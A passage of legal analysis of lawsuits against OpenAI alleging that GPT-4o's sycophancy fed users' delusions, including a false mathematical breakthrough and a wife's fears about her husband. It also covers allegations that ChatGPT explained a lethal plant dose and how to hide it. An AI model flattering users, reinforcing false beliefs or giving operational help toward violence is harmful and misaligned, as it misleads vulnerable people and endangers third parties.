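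The evidence on sycophancy is better because researchers have deliberately varied it in experiments. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also had participants discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more neutral one. Those who were flattered became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person, and they trusted the model more. Gates says something similar happened in his marriage, on a much larger scale. However, feeling surer of oneself in a quarrel is very different from psychosis, and even more different from trying to kill someone.

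OpenAI has confirmed part of the sycophancy claim. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that praised users so lavishly that the company began withdrawing it three days later. In early May it explained that it trains its models by rewarding replies that score well on several measures, and that for this update it had added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that ChatGPT's memory could make the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that it did so broadly.

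This admission helps the plaintiffs because it shows how ordinary product decisions can produce a sycophantic model. But it covers only one update, which most users had for a few days. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update came out. The Gates chats in the police affidavit began in July, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. To win, these plaintiffs have to show that GPT-4o was too sycophantic even without that update.

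OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that its safety training could weaken over long conversations. That is good evidence of a danger, but it doesn't show that OpenAI built the model to keep people talking, which the plaintiffs also allege. They may not need to prove that purpose for strict product liability, but they would need something like it for punitive damages.

The lawyers' broadest scientific claim is that ChatGPT and similar chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users." Their petition to group the cases together, which San Francisco Superior Court granted, offers little evidence for this. Four of the five health studies in its footnotes date from 2021 or 2023, before GPT-4o existed, and one of those is a review of brain scans in people with schizophrenia or at risk of it. The fifth, from 2025, is a pilot study of chatbots meant to ease the psychological burden on young cancer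 patients. Such a petition isn't meant to prove medical causation, and the lawyers say they have retained experts, but those experts will need much better evidence.

### The allegation of rushed testing

The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI knew about the danger, or would have known if it had tested GPT-4o properly. Tech Justice Law Project (2025) alleges a "hurried release" without proper testing or safeguards. The November 2025 complaints allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to release GPT-4o before a competing announcement by Google, despite internal warnings that the model was dangerously sycophantic.

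Sam Altman is a defendant because the plaintiffs say he was personally responsible. Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, the case of Canadian businessman Allan Brooks, alleges that Altman and OpenAI skipped meaningful testing and followed a strategy of releasing powerful products to the public and learning from what happened. Because a chief executive isn't liable for everything his company does, the plaintiffs will have to tie Altman to specific decisions, most obviously the choice of the launch date. Internal messages from the spring of 2024 would be the best evidence for or against that.

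OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but the eight plaintiffs in the petition say their harms arose in or after April 2025. OpenAI changed the model several times in between under the same name, and a few more weeks of testing in 2024 could not have caught behavior introduced in 2025. If the flattery was there from the start, the plaintiffs have to explain why their cases begin eleven months later. One possible explanation is that a tolerable level of sycophancy became dangerous when combined with ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI expanded in April 2025 to draw on all of a user's past chats.

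The plaintiffs may have a better case about testing in 2025 than about the launch. OpenAI acknowledged in its May 2025 explanation that some expert testers had thought the April update felt slightly off. The company released it despite this warning because its other tests looked good and users in a trial had liked the update. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Most plaintiffs' claims don't concern the few days the explanation covers, but if OpenAI wasn't testing for sycophancy in April 2025, it presumably hadn't been doing so at earlier releases either.

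In *Raine*, the one suit where OpenAI's answer has drawn much attention, the company told the court that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT caused his suicide (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, so product liability law does not apply to it (Focal News, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). If a court accepts that argument, the two-part test for defective designs will no longer apply, and the plaintiffs will have to prove negligence instead.

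### Allan Brooks's 21 days

The Brooks case applies the theory to harm other than death. Brooks, a 48-year-old entrepreneur from Ontario with no history of mental illness, had used ChatGPT for months without trouble. Then, he alleges, it became affectionate and flattering and persuaded him that he had discovered a groundbreaking mathematical theory. He spent more than 300 hours talking to it over 21 days, or over 14 hours a day, and withdrew from his family and his business. He says the chatbot urged him to announce the discovery widely, and that doing so wrecked his reputation.

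In this account, each of the features named in the petition played a part. Memory carried the theory from one session to the next, flattery made him believe it, and follow-up questions kept him working on it. Tech Justice Law brings claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, and a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law.

Brooks's case has an advantage over most of the others because mathematics can be checked. If the logs show that ChatGPT called worthless formulas a breakthrough, he doesn't need a psychiatrist to prove that the replies were wrong. He can also point to an obvious safer design, a model that tells users when their proofs don't work or when it can't judge them.

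Causation is harder to establish, because using ChatGPT fourteen hours a day could cause a breakdown or be an early symptom of one already under way. His clean medical history makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since people with clean histories can have first episodes.

His account also leaves some doubt about what changed. His lawyers say the trouble started when OpenAI released GPT-4o, after months in which he had used "earlier versions of the product without incident." But GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's standard model since May 2024. If he began using ChatGPT after that, he probably used GPT-4o during at least some of the trouble-free months too, and the change must have come from an update. OpenAI's records should show which version he used each day.

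### How Gates differs

Gates's case begins much like Brooks's, with a user who takes up ChatGPT for work, conversations that turn personal, and a chatbot that allegedly feeds a false belief. But Brooks was hurt by his own false belief, while Gates says he was hurt by what another person did after talking to ChatGPT. Gates therefore has to prove one more step between the chatbot and the harm, which is that person's deliberate act.

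Bystanders can bring product claims in California. The state's supreme court held in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969) that people hurt by somebody else's defective car could sue its maker under strict liability. The driver in that case hadn't meant to hit anyone, though, and OpenAI will surely argue that this is the decisive difference.

The failure-to-warn claim also fits Gates poorly. Brooks can argue that a warning about long sessions or false praise might have made him stop. Gates would have to show that his wife would have heeded such a warning, or that OpenAI should have warned him directly, which is a different and more demanding duty.

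He also can't use a legal argument available to some of the bereaved families. In four of the November 2025 suits, the plaintiffs rely on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, which doesn't help him because he says someone else tried to poison him.

Another difference is that the question of whether Brooks's theory worked is settled, while Cheryl Gates's fears about her husband are in dispute. The alleged calculations are a simpler matter. If ChatGPT gave her operational detail about poison, it failed to refuse when it should have, and that failure would be serious even in a chatbot with a cold tone, no memory and no tendency to flatter. Gates might do better to put this claim first and treat her emotional dependence as background.

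In April 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, citing related cases in state court. U.S. District Judge Richard Seeborg refused, partly because the alleged harms differed, including violence to a third party and suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He was deciding which court should hear the case and did not rule on liability, but his reasoning suggests that Gates can't count on winning just because the families of suicide victims win.

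### One judge for 33 lawsuits

California lets one judge manage similar cases filed in different counties. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law asked for this in November 2025 for eight suits then in Los Angeles and San Francisco. They estimated that preparing the suits for trial would require depositions, or sworn interviews, of at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Without coordination, the same employees might have to answer the same questions in each case, and judges might reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

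Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted the request on 3 February 2026. By then the group had grown to twelve cases, with new ones from San Diego and Alameda counties. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raine family opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of a woman whose son killed her. The *Raine* case was the oldest, and Murphy's order froze all twelve cases, including any further argument about whether the complaints were legally valid, until a coordination judge took over.

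Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate lawsuit, with its own evidence and damages, and the cases need not go to trial together or even in the same place. The coordination judge decides how lawyers gather evidence and rules on legal questions that the cases share. In an earlier case involving some 600 breast-implant suits, a California appeals court said that the judge could also split off any defendant whose position was unique. Gates or OpenAI might one day use that argument, since his case is unusual in a group that mostly involves suicides and breakdowns.

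The judge is now Ethan Schulman. In July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told him that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In early August he approved a leadership team of four co-lead counsel, a liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). He warned the lawyers to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they didn't. Focal News reported that there were 33 suits by 1 December.

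Ten months after Murphy's order, the known rulings still deal only with how the cases are organized. There are no reports of a trial date or of a ruling on a demurrer, the motion OpenAI could use to ask Schulman to throw out claims before trial. Swift expected the litigation to last for years. Schulman's decision on whether ChatGPT is a product will probably matter more to all 33 plaintiffs than anything in their individual chat logs.

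It isn't clear whether *Gates* is one of the 33. Tech Justice Law expected all four of its October suits to join, and Focal News counts *Habib* among the coordinated cases, so *Gates* may well be among them too. But a lawyer's expectation is not enough to add a case. Murphy declined to include *Knowlton*, an extra suit on a spreadsheet the petitioners sent him, because he had no sign that they had given proper notice.

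Joining the larger group would help Gates, a single plaintiff with thin medical evidence, because he could use whatever the group learns about how OpenAI built and tested GPT-4o. But it would slow his case to the pace of the whole group.

The coordination covers only California's state courts, so Schulman's rulings won't bind the nine courts hearing other states' suits against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued in their own states in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged, but their main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety.

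### What a court could still change after GPT-4o's retirement

Both sides can cite the protests that led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers in August 2025. OpenAI can argue that people valued the model's warmth, which counts as a benefit when a court weighs the design. The plaintiffs can argue that customers' grief over discontinued software shows the dependence they allege.

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. At that point, outside software developers could still use the model.

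GPT-4o's retirement doesn't affect claims for damages over past harm, but it may affect the evidence. California bars plaintiffs from using a later safety fix to prove that a company was negligent. The state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the ban doesn't apply to strict product liability. If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs could try to present the retirement as a safety fix. OpenAI would answer that hardly anyone still used the model.

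An injunction is harder to get, because a court normally requires evidence that the harm is likely to continue. The Habib family's suit may matter most here. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for things like schoolwork. His father alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and led him toward dark ideas about life. According to the suit, Mathias told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March 2026, and it did not end the conversation or alert anyone.

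Those last conversations took place after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so they must have been with a later model, even though Tech Justice Law still refers to "GPT-4o's design and deployment" in its press release about the suit. This weakens any claim that GPT-4o was uniquely dangerous. But if the allegations are true, retiring GPT-4o didn't solve the problem, and the plaintiffs would need to show that to get an order covering ChatGPT as it is now.

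Some parts of the Habib complaint are more persuasive than others. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Eudaimonia is the Greek term for a life well lived, and any long conversation about ancient ethics would use it often. ChatGPT's alleged response to a child who said he was thinking of suicide is far more serious.

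California courts can act quickly when a request is narrow. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account of Jane Doe's former partner blocked and to give Doe's lawyers his chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Doe's lawyer said the ruling took less than one business day. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order was a small burden.

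Gates wants an order covering how ChatGPT treats all users, and a judge who granted it would need a way to check that OpenAI was complying each time it replaced a model. An order to test each new model for sycophancy in long conversations and publish the results would be much easier to supervise. It would also address the testing gap that OpenAI admitted to in May 2025.

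## How OpenAI disputes legal responsibility for users' violence

There are no reports that OpenAI has answered James Gates's complaint or filed a demurrer seeking to dismiss his claims. Its response could take a while if his case joins the coordinated group in San Francisco. The February order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) paused the first twelve cases, which made OpenAI's earlier request for a pause moot.

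OpenAI's response to Gates must therefore be inferred from its responses to others. Daily Pioneer notes that chatbot companies in pending cases have argued that their output is protected speech and that product liability law doesn't apply to it. They have also denied direct responsibility for users' crimes. The best guide to *Gates* is a motion that OpenAI filed in September 2026 over the shooting at Florida State University, because in that case, too, the plaintiff wasn't the ChatGPT user.

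### The Florida State University motion to dismiss

The April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, has led to at least three federal lawsuits against OpenAI. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died, sued in May 2026. Elizabeth Mall, a bystander hit by gunfire, sued on 14 July (*Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2026). Another survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, according to Sutton's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026).

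Joshi claims negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026). Battery looks like the weakest claim because it normally requires intent to cause harmful contact, and nobody suggests that OpenAI wanted anyone shot.

OpenAI's motion mainly argues that the company had no way of knowing what the gunman intended and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360 identifies the plaintiff only as a woman, which fits both Joshi and Mall. In October Joshi told the court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not shield OpenAI's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported, so OpenAI has evidently raised a free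 speech defense against her as well. By early December there were no reports of a decision.

On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. The judge must therefore assume, as Mall alleges, that ChatGPT discussed suicide, school shootings and the campus with the gunman in the days and hours before the attack. That makes it awkward for OpenAI to argue at this stage that it could not have known. OpenAI can still argue that the gunman's questions don't reveal a plan, or that nobody at the company read them.

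The timing of the messages also matters, because software has to flag a message, a reviewer has to read it and the police have to find the user before the shooting. An hour leaves almost no time for this, but several days is plenty. When each message was sent is a question of evidence, so a judge who thinks the timing is important has a reason to let the case continue. A judge can decide without evidence whether OpenAI owed these plaintiffs any duty, because that is mostly a question of law. Disputing that duty is probably OpenAI's best chance of ending the case early.

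A ruling in Mall's case wouldn't bind the San Francisco court. Her case is in federal court because she and OpenAI are from different states, so the judge would apply state law, presumably Florida's. Judge Ethan Schulman, who runs the coordinated California cases, could disagree with the decision.

### Whether OpenAI had to warn anyone

American law doesn't generally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person, but it makes exceptions for certain special relationships. The best-known California case is *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which a patient told a university therapist that he meant to kill a woman and later did so. The state's supreme court held that a therapist who recognizes, or should recognize, such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The legislature later narrowed the rule to serious threats against a victim the therapist can reasonably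 identify.

OpenAI can argue that it is not anyone's therapist, that it has hundreds of millions of users and that its staff never see most of what those users write. The plaintiffs answer that ChatGPT behaves like a therapist and that OpenAI chose to watch for violent users. Jane Doe, who is suing over a former partner's stalking, included a claim for unlicensed psychological counseling, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Mall quotes OpenAI's account of how it sends threatening conversations to human reviewers, and argues that this process is a design feature like any other.

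The account Mall quotes was published by OpenAI in August 2025, four months after the shooting. It shows what the company said it was doing by then. It may well describe an older system, but her lawyers will need internal records to prove that reviewers were already doing this in April.

Another policy objection to basing a duty on monitoring is that a company could avoid the duty by not monitoring. The law already limits this problem, because someone who voluntarily takes on a protective task is usually liable to outsiders only if their carelessness made the danger worse, if somebody relied on them, or if the task was a duty someone else already owed the victim. Gates would struggle to show reliance, since he didn't know about the chats and can't have been counting on OpenAI to read them.

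The Doe case offers the strongest argument for a legal duty, because Doe says she told OpenAI about the danger herself. In her request for an emergency order, which The Volokh Conspiracy excerpts, she says OpenAI cut off the man's access, restored it the next day and apologized to him. She then sent a notice identifying him as her stalker. According to her, OpenAI called the notice "extremely serious and troubling" and promised action, but took none.

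According to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with her claim that she notified the company earlier, unless OpenAI meant a later warning from her lawyers. If her notice exists and has an earlier date, OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that it couldn't have known. The emergency order she won in April doesn't settle whether OpenAI had a legal duty to her.

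Gates sent no such notice, and no public evidence shows that an employee saw his wife's chats while they were going on. His case therefore depends on what counts as a company's knowledge. A court could count only what OpenAI's staff have read, but the company would then benefit from employing fewer reviewers. Counting everything its software has processed would make OpenAI responsible for every message anyone types, which no court is likely to accept. A rule based on whether the software flagged the conversation would make more sense, though it would still favor a company whose software is bad at flagging.

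The plaintiffs can respond that ChatGPT helped create the danger, so they aren't asking OpenAI to rescue anyone. A company that creates a risk owes ordinary care to the people it endangers, even without a special relationship. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a traveling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another motorist off the road, and the motorist died. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station and rejected its free-speech defense.

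*Weirum* may be the most useful precedent Gates has. The station had only broadcast words, and teenage listeners' driving killed a man who had no connection with the station. But the station had urged its listeners to hurry, and the teenagers were reckless without meaning to hurt anybody. OpenAI would argue that a deliberate poisoning, if there was one, is a different kind of act.

### Foreseeability and the user's own crime

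OpenAI could be denying that it foresaw violence by users in general or that it foresaw this particular attack. The difference matters in Florida, where the state supreme court held in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that duty depends on whether the defendant's conduct created a general risk of harm. The court treated whether the particular injury was foreseeable as a question of causation.

The plaintiffs should win on the general question of whether OpenAI could foresee that some users would seek help with violence, since it trains ChatGPT to refuse such requests. Whether OpenAI should have foreseen this particular attack is a harder question. Joshi's complaint alleges that it should have realized that "the combination of Ikner's inputs" would lead to mass casualties, according to LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). The questions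 from Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the shooting, look like a plan now because everyone knows what happened next. Most people who ask about past school shootings are presumably students, reporters or worried parents, and OpenAI would need to show how often harmless users enter a similar combination.

A user's crime can also be a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the legal link between the defendant and the harm. OpenAI would argue that the shooter chose to shoot and that the responsibility is his. But California's standard jury instruction requires the defendant to prove that someone committed a deliberate or criminal act, and that the defendant neither knew nor could reasonably have foreseen that a person was likely to take advantage of the situation to commit such an act. If a product is alleged to be defective precisely because it helps people commit violence, it would be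 odd for that violence to excuse its maker.

To use this defense in *Gates*, OpenAI would have to prove that Cheryl Gates did something that North Carolina prosecutors concluded they could not prove. OpenAI would much rather argue that nobody has shown there was a poisoning. Defendants may plead inconsistent defenses in the alternative, and OpenAI probably will, but a jury might notice the contradiction. Cheryl Gates isn't known to be a party to the suit, so she may have no lawyer present when both sides discuss her conduct.

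Even a plaintiff who defeats the superseding-cause defense may collect only part of the damages from OpenAI. Under Proposition 51, which California voters passed in 1986, each defendant pays only its share of damages for things like pain and distress. If a jury assigned OpenAI a tenth of the fault, OpenAI would owe a tenth of those damages. Much of the compensation Gates seeks is for distress.

In *Raine*, the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide, OpenAI has mainly argued that ChatGPT did not cause his death. The company told the court that the boy's full chat history shows this, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The plaintiffs' lawyers could fairly ask why ChatGPT continued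 the conversations after recognizing the danger 100 times. Still, OpenAI will probably make the same argument in the Gates case and search the logs for refusals, cautions and suggestions that Cheryl Gates call a doctor or a lawyer, which her husband's lawyers would have had no reason to quote.

### Information that anyone could find

OpenAI's public defense in the Florida case is that ChatGPT gave the gunman factual answers with "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity." Martin (2026), *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*, attributes the statement to OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri. Reason makes the same case more sharply, objecting to the word "advised" and arguing that the questions weren't obviously those of a murderer.

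No rule of law excuses a defendant because its information was public, but public availability bears on whether the plaintiff can prove carelessness and causation. A company isn't obviously careless if it repeats what any library holds, and ChatGPT may not have caused a crime that the user could have planned with a search engine. Mall alleges that the gunman "would have been unable" to carry out the attack without ChatGPT. That is a very strong claim and may be hard to defend, since people carried out mass shootings long before chatbots existed. Joshi's claim is safer because it leaves room for other causes. Her complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls the unsafe condition of the product "a substantial factor in causing the harm."

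The plaintiffs' better reply is that a chatbot can combine scattered facts, fit them to a user's own weapon, place and time, and answer follow-up questions. An expert could test how much this adds to a search engine by giving the same task to people with and without ChatGPT and comparing the results, but no such evidence appears in the reporting on these suits.

In *Gates*, the defense would cover some of the alleged replies better than others. Screenshots filed with the complaint show ChatGPT explaining how much of a common garden plant could be fatal and how someone might hide it, according to Daily Pioneer. Gardening guides list the plant as poisonous, but they don't explain how to conceal it or calculate amounts for an adult of a stated weight. The defense doesn't help against the other half of Gates's case, his allegation that ChatGPT fed Cheryl Gates's belief that her husband was spying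 on her, because no public source could have told her that.

### Speech or product

OpenAI has two related arguments, and it could lose one and still win the other. First, the First Amendment limits lawsuits as well as statutes, so a court generally can't make someone pay for protected speech. Second, strict liability applies to products, and courts have been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher wasn't strictly liable for the book's contents. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like an instrument.

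The leading ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit Tech Justice Law helped bring. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. The defendants argued that the First Amendment covers even "allegedly harmful speech, including speech allegedly resulting in suicide," according to Futurism. Character.AI cited failed suits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons, and its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference," according to Courthouse News.

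TLPC, a University of Colorado law clinic, filed a brief on the other side, arguing that a language model's output isn't speech because the model produces text statistically and has no intent to express anything. The clinic compared the issue with copyright, which doesn't protect work without a human author. As a fallback, it said the court needed facts before it could decide.

Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds on 21 May 2025, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that the Character A.I. LLM's output is speech." But she found that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, according to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment*, so it could still argue later that users have a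 right to receive the output.

Conway treated the app as a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app itself, such as the lack of an age check, and not from ideas or expressions within it. That was narrower than many headlines suggested. She let the product and negligence claims go forward and dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Tech Justice Law Project, writing about its own case, called the decision historic and said it reached the core issue of whether the language model is a defective product. But the decision only allowed Garcia to try to prove a defect.

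On 15 July 2025, Conway denied the defendants' request for permission to appeal immediately, according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The parties later settled, as TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) notes, so no higher court reviewed the ruling and no jury heard the evidence. The ruling is one trial judge's opinion from an early stage of the case, and it is less persuasive in San Francisco than in Florida.

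Free-speech groups think the decision is wrong. One of them, FIRE, argued in a brief that it departs from a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. FIRE has a point that a chatbot's output is speech. People chose the training data and decided how the model should talk and what it should refuse, and users read the results for the same reasons they read anything else. It would be strange if the government could ban a chatbot from criticizing the president on the ground that nobody was speaking. But a court can accept that ChatGPT's output is speech and still find OpenAI liable, because some speech gets little protection.

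The most relevant example is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had agreed, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI will not agree to anything similar, and its policies forbid such uses, so *Rice* helps the plaintiffs less than its facts suggest.

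In another 2025 ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over false statements ChatGPT made about him. Mondaq contrasts that ruling's apparent treatment of ChatGPT's output as speech with Conway's skepticism. But defamation law concerns statements, so a judge could easily treat output as speech in that case without deciding whether a chatbot's design can be defective. Neither decision involved a user who hurt somebody else, and Judge Seeborg's procedural ruling of April 2026 didn't address the speech or product questions.

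Gates's most serious allegation, that ChatGPT gave his wife operational answers about poison, is also the most vulnerable to *Winter* and the First Amendment, because it is about what the words said. His claims about memory and constant agreement look more like claims about design and fit Conway's reasoning better, but the harm those features did is harder to prove. His lawyers may try to describe the operational answers as a failure of the refusal system, which is a piece of engineering. Whether a judge accepts that will depend a good deal on whether the judge sees ChatGPT as more like an encyclopedia or more like an instrument.

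Congress could settle whether AI counts as a product. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. OpenAI might cite the bill as evidence that existing law doesn't already do this, but the evidence would be weak, since legislators often propose bills that restate what they think the law already is.

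Broad liability would also harm other users. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, and predicts that developers will respond by restricting what their models will say. A woman who really fears that her husband is poisoning her would be among the first refused help. The harm would be smaller if courts limited liability to help with things like dosage calculations and concealment, which she doesn't need.

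### Section 230 and the terms of use

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a victim usually can't sue a social network over a user's post. There is no sign that OpenAI has invoked it in the cases over users' violence. It would be a poor fit because ChatGPT writes its own replies, and the law doesn't protect a company for content it helped create. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much about AI-generated text during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, although his remark has no legal force.

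The defense would also be hard to reconcile with the argument that ChatGPT's replies are OpenAI's own protected speech, because it treats them as information from someone else. OpenAI could try to avoid the contradiction by relying on users' right to receive the replies, as Character.AI did.

Social media companies have a much stronger claim to Section 230 than OpenAI, because their users write the posts, but they have still lost on that defense in California. Atkins (2025) reported in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that a state judge rejected it again in November 2025, in cases over young users' mental health, and sent three of the cases toward trial. Those plaintiffs challenged the design of the apps instead of individual posts, and Tech Justice Law's clients do much the same with ChatGPT.

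OpenAI has relied more on its terms of use. In *Raine*, it told the court that the boy had broken rules against using ChatGPT for self-harm and against minors using it without a parent's consent. A contract can limit what a customer may claim, and misuse can be a defense to product liability if the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it.

Neither argument works well against bystanders. James Gates isn't suing over his own use of ChatGPT, and a contract between OpenAI and his wife can't waive his rights. The misuse argument also partly undermines itself, because OpenAI's rules prohibit using ChatGPT to hurt people, and a company writes such a rule because it expects some customers to try. A user's breach of the terms may persuade a jury to put more of the blame on the user, but it is hard to see how it could end a bystander's case.

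### What Gates would have to prove

To win a negligence claim, Gates has to prove duty, breach, causation and harm. In a strict product liability claim, he would have to prove a defect instead of a breach, along with causation and harm.

| Element | What Gates has to prove | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | OpenAI owed reasonable care to people whom its users might hurt | Legal precedent, and internal records of the risks OpenAI knew about |
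| Breach | ChatGPT's design or replies fell short of that care | Complete chat logs, the model version for each chat, and safety tests |
| Causation | The failure was a substantial factor in what happened to him | Dates of chats, purchases and illness, testimony from his wife, and expert opinion |
| Harm | He suffered an injury or loss that the law compensates | Toxicology results, medical records, therapy records and accounts |

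The court may first have to decide which state's law applies. Gates is suing in California, but he lives in North Carolina and says he fell ill there, and North Carolina doesn't allow strict liability in product cases. A California court weighs the interests of both states. In 2010, the California Supreme Court applied Oklahoma law to an asbestos claim because the exposure had happened in Oklahoma. Gates can argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in San Francisco and that California has an interest in how its companies behave. If the court applies North Carolina law, he loses his strict liability claims regardless of how it classifies ChatGPT.

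He should argue duty from ordinary care and *Weirum*, with *Tarasoff* as a fallback. He has one advantage over the Florida plaintiffs because he was a single identifiable person, not an unknown member of a crowd. But his wife allegedly presented herself as the likely victim, so OpenAI has a stronger argument than in Florida that it couldn't have known.

Breach is his strongest element if the complete logs look like the excerpts. Under OpenAI's own policy, ChatGPT should not give operational detail that enables violence. Breaking a company policy isn't automatically negligence, but it makes the answers hard to defend to a jury. OpenAI's best response would be that a frightened woman asked about a danger in her home and got useful information. That works for questions about symptoms but doesn't explain an answer about hiding the substance, if there was one.

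To recover damages for his illness, Gates must prove that ChatGPT's replies changed what his wife believed or was able to do, that she then put something harmful in his drink, and that the substance made him ill. The logs can help prove the first point. For the other two, he has the note, the unexplained residue and his own account of his symptoms.

The dropped prosecution doesn't decide any of this, because the standard of proof is lower in a civil case. The prosecution also ended without a judgment, so a civil court has no finding of fact to follow. A civil jury that thought it 60% likely that a poisoning had made him ill would find for him on that point, while a criminal jury with the same view would have to acquit.

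Even under the lower standard, Gates may struggle to prove what made him ill. A California plaintiff who blames a substance for an illness normally needs a medical expert to say that it was the probable cause. Gates had no blood test and saw no doctor, so an expert would have little medical evidence to work with. OpenAI's expert could point out that too much caffeine can also cause heart symptoms and jitters, and Court TV described the drink as an energy drink. Caffeine would be a harder explanation to support for three days of severe confusion. The video his son filmed may help Gates show that he was ill, but he must also show the jury why. If the police still have the container, identifying the residue in a lab could help Gates more than anything in the chat logs, or it could ruin his claim for the illness.

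His wife could fill some of these gaps, but she may well refuse to testify. The state can usually bring charges again after a prosecutor dismisses them, so she could still invoke her right not to incriminate herself. A California jury isn't allowed to draw any conclusion from that refusal. She might instead testify that she never put anything in a drink, in which case the only eyewitness would support OpenAI's defense.

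The remaining harm is the distress Gates says he suffered from discovering the note and reading the chats. This is the easiest harm to prove, but it is harder to recover damages for. The California Supreme Court held in *Burgess v. Superior Court* (1992) that carelessly causing distress is not a separate kind of claim, and that the plaintiff must show the defendant owed him a duty. If a judge accepts that OpenAI owed Gates ordinary care, the company will still argue that the duty covers poisoning and not the shock of learning what his wife had typed. Gates would have a much stronger claim if he could prove even a brief physical injury, because an injured person can recover for the distress that came with the injury.

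## Lawsuits saying ChatGPT reinforced delusions about a victim

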